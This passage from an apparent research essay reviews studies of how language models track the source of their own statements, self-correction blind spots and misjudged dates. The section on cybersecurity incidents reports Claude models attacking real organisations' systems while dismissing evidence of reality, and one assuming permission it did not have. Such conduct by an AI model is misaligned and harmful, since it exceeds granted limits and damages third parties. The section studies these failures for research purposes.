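A model can discount its own guesses only if it can identify them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted Johnson and Raye's approach for six versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama. In some trials, a model received two words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received one word and had to make up the second. It then had to identify the source of the second word.

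Every model correctly identified all the words it had made up when asked immediately. When asked only after a whole series of words, the models identified 48% of their own words and 66% of the words they had received. Without feedback, these figures were 38% and 76%. Most models were then close to chance at telling the two kinds apart and tended to answer that a word had come from outside, though Llama 3.3 70B did much better. After the delay, the models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

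This resembles the bias that psychologists find in people, but people must rely on memory, while the answer should still have been in the model's context. The researchers left the context length at the software's default setting. If that was too short for the longer series, the models may have lost the earliest words. The experiment also used only word pairs and fairly small models.

A larger model showed signs of a more specific check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's hidden states from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on whether the word matched those earlier states,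 and not only on the text.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise text they have generated. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was told that researchers might have written the beginning of its reply and was asked whether they had. Even a model that recognised its own text perfectly would still need to tell whether that text was a guess. It could have written "Ashby" because it had learned the schoolteacher's birthplace or because it had picked a town at random.

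### Correcting an answer midway

If models treated their own words exactly like other people's, they would correct an error equally often in either. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

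Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error but only 21% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5%.

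These models treat their own words as more reliable than words from others. The content of the training text predicts this difference, though Ortega's argument alone does not. People often correct others in print, but they usually fix their own mistakes before anyone sees them. Tsui counted words that can signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of example responses used for post-training. The typical example had none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of responses by reasoning models.

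Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12% of the errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, compared with 84% with reasoning on. The parameters were the same each time and "Wait" gives no information about the problem, so the model already had the ability to correct these errors. Further training on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced a small Llama model's blind spot by 76%.

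Real mistakes are harder to correct than these figures suggest. Tsui also showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4% to 11%, and may have been unable to recognise the rest at all. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, but they had chosen tasks in which each false claim was easy to check.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy when an error was planted in its reasoning, though every model tested sometimes recovered.

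A model doesn't always write down its corrections. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the working of school maths problems. The R1 models reached the right answer without correcting the error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 43% of these errors, and from 82% on a set of harder problems.

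Planted errors may also be easier to overcome than a model's own. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which models decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers inserted into the reasoning had little effect on the decision, often because the model ignored or soon contradicted them. Sentences that the model itself generated when it was rerun had much larger effects. The recovery rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate how often models recover from their own.

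### The date and the surroundings

A chatbot may also have to judge facts about its own situation, such as the date. People use a model for months or years after its training text ends. If neither the prompt nor a search gives the date, the model can only estimate it from the training text, and the estimate will usually be too early. This is how Bing could insist in February 2023 that the year was 2022. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy described a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3, which denied that it was 2025 and called the articles and images he showed it fake. It stopped disputing the date after he turned on its search tool.

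The wrong estimate follows from the training data, and some doubt about a user's claim is reasonable because people do try to trick chatbots. Keeping the estimate as contrary evidence builds up is harder to justify. Self-conditioning may contribute to this persistence, since each denial joins the context and makes another more likely. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier denials from such a conversation and presenting the same evidence again.

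The same problem can have serious consequences when a model acts in the world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined security exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later found that the models had tended to dismiss or misread considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

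Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. GPT-4 did something similar when it rejected its own factors in a new conversation. But the copies also hadn't seen the instructions, which said the exercise was simulated and so gave the original model a good reason to think so. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much the model's own earlier reasoning contributed to its belief that everything was simulated. Researchers could find out by keeping the instructions and deleting only the reasoning.

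Mistaken belief also can't explain everything the model did. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore also describes the behaviour as reckless. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

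Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. It appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it directly. Adding more training environments designed to improve the models' conduct reduced it.

### What a reality-testing explanation adds

The evidence suggests that language models can often check a statement but don't do so while they are continuing their own text. GPT-4 recognised most of its invented factors, reasoning models recover from many planted errors, and some models have internal signals that they lack an answer, so models do have some capacity for reality-testing. The singleton rate doesn't cover errors that come from failing to use this capacity. Such failures also explain why a new conversation or the word "Wait" can help, although neither supplies new evidence.

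Much of this follows from next-token training anyway. That training gives a base model no reason to treat a statement as less reliable because the model wrote it, and few writers in the training text correct themselves. Hargadon's own example also fits. He reports that Claude defended a false claim about how much water an AI-written email uses, then told him to read research that it had not read. He attributes this to the many people in the training text who defend themselves when caught in an error, an explanation that doesn't require the model to lack an ability to test reality.

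The two explanations differ on what the network contains. If models fail because they can't do reality monitoring, they should have no usable record of which statements were guesses. If the next-token explanation is right, they may have such a record, but training on other people's text did not teach them to use it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities with invented people, each born in one of two towns. In one condition, the model would pick the town itself. In the other, it would repeat the town given in a document. Both replies would contain the same sentence in the same place, and the prompts would be equally long. Researchers would then measure the probability the model assigns to that town and how much a contrary hint changes it. They would also train a probe to distinguish the two conditions using the hidden states after the sentence, and test it on documents with new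 wording so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising the prompt.

If the model is equally sure of the town in both conditions but the probe can still tell them apart, the model has a record of its guess and doesn't use it, as the next-token account allows. If every probe tried fails, the model more likely has no such record, though a better probe might still find one. Running the experiment on an OLMo model after each stage of training would also test Douglas and colleagues' prediction that training a model on its own corrected guesses should make it less sure of the towns it picked, even if it learns nothing new about where anyone was born.
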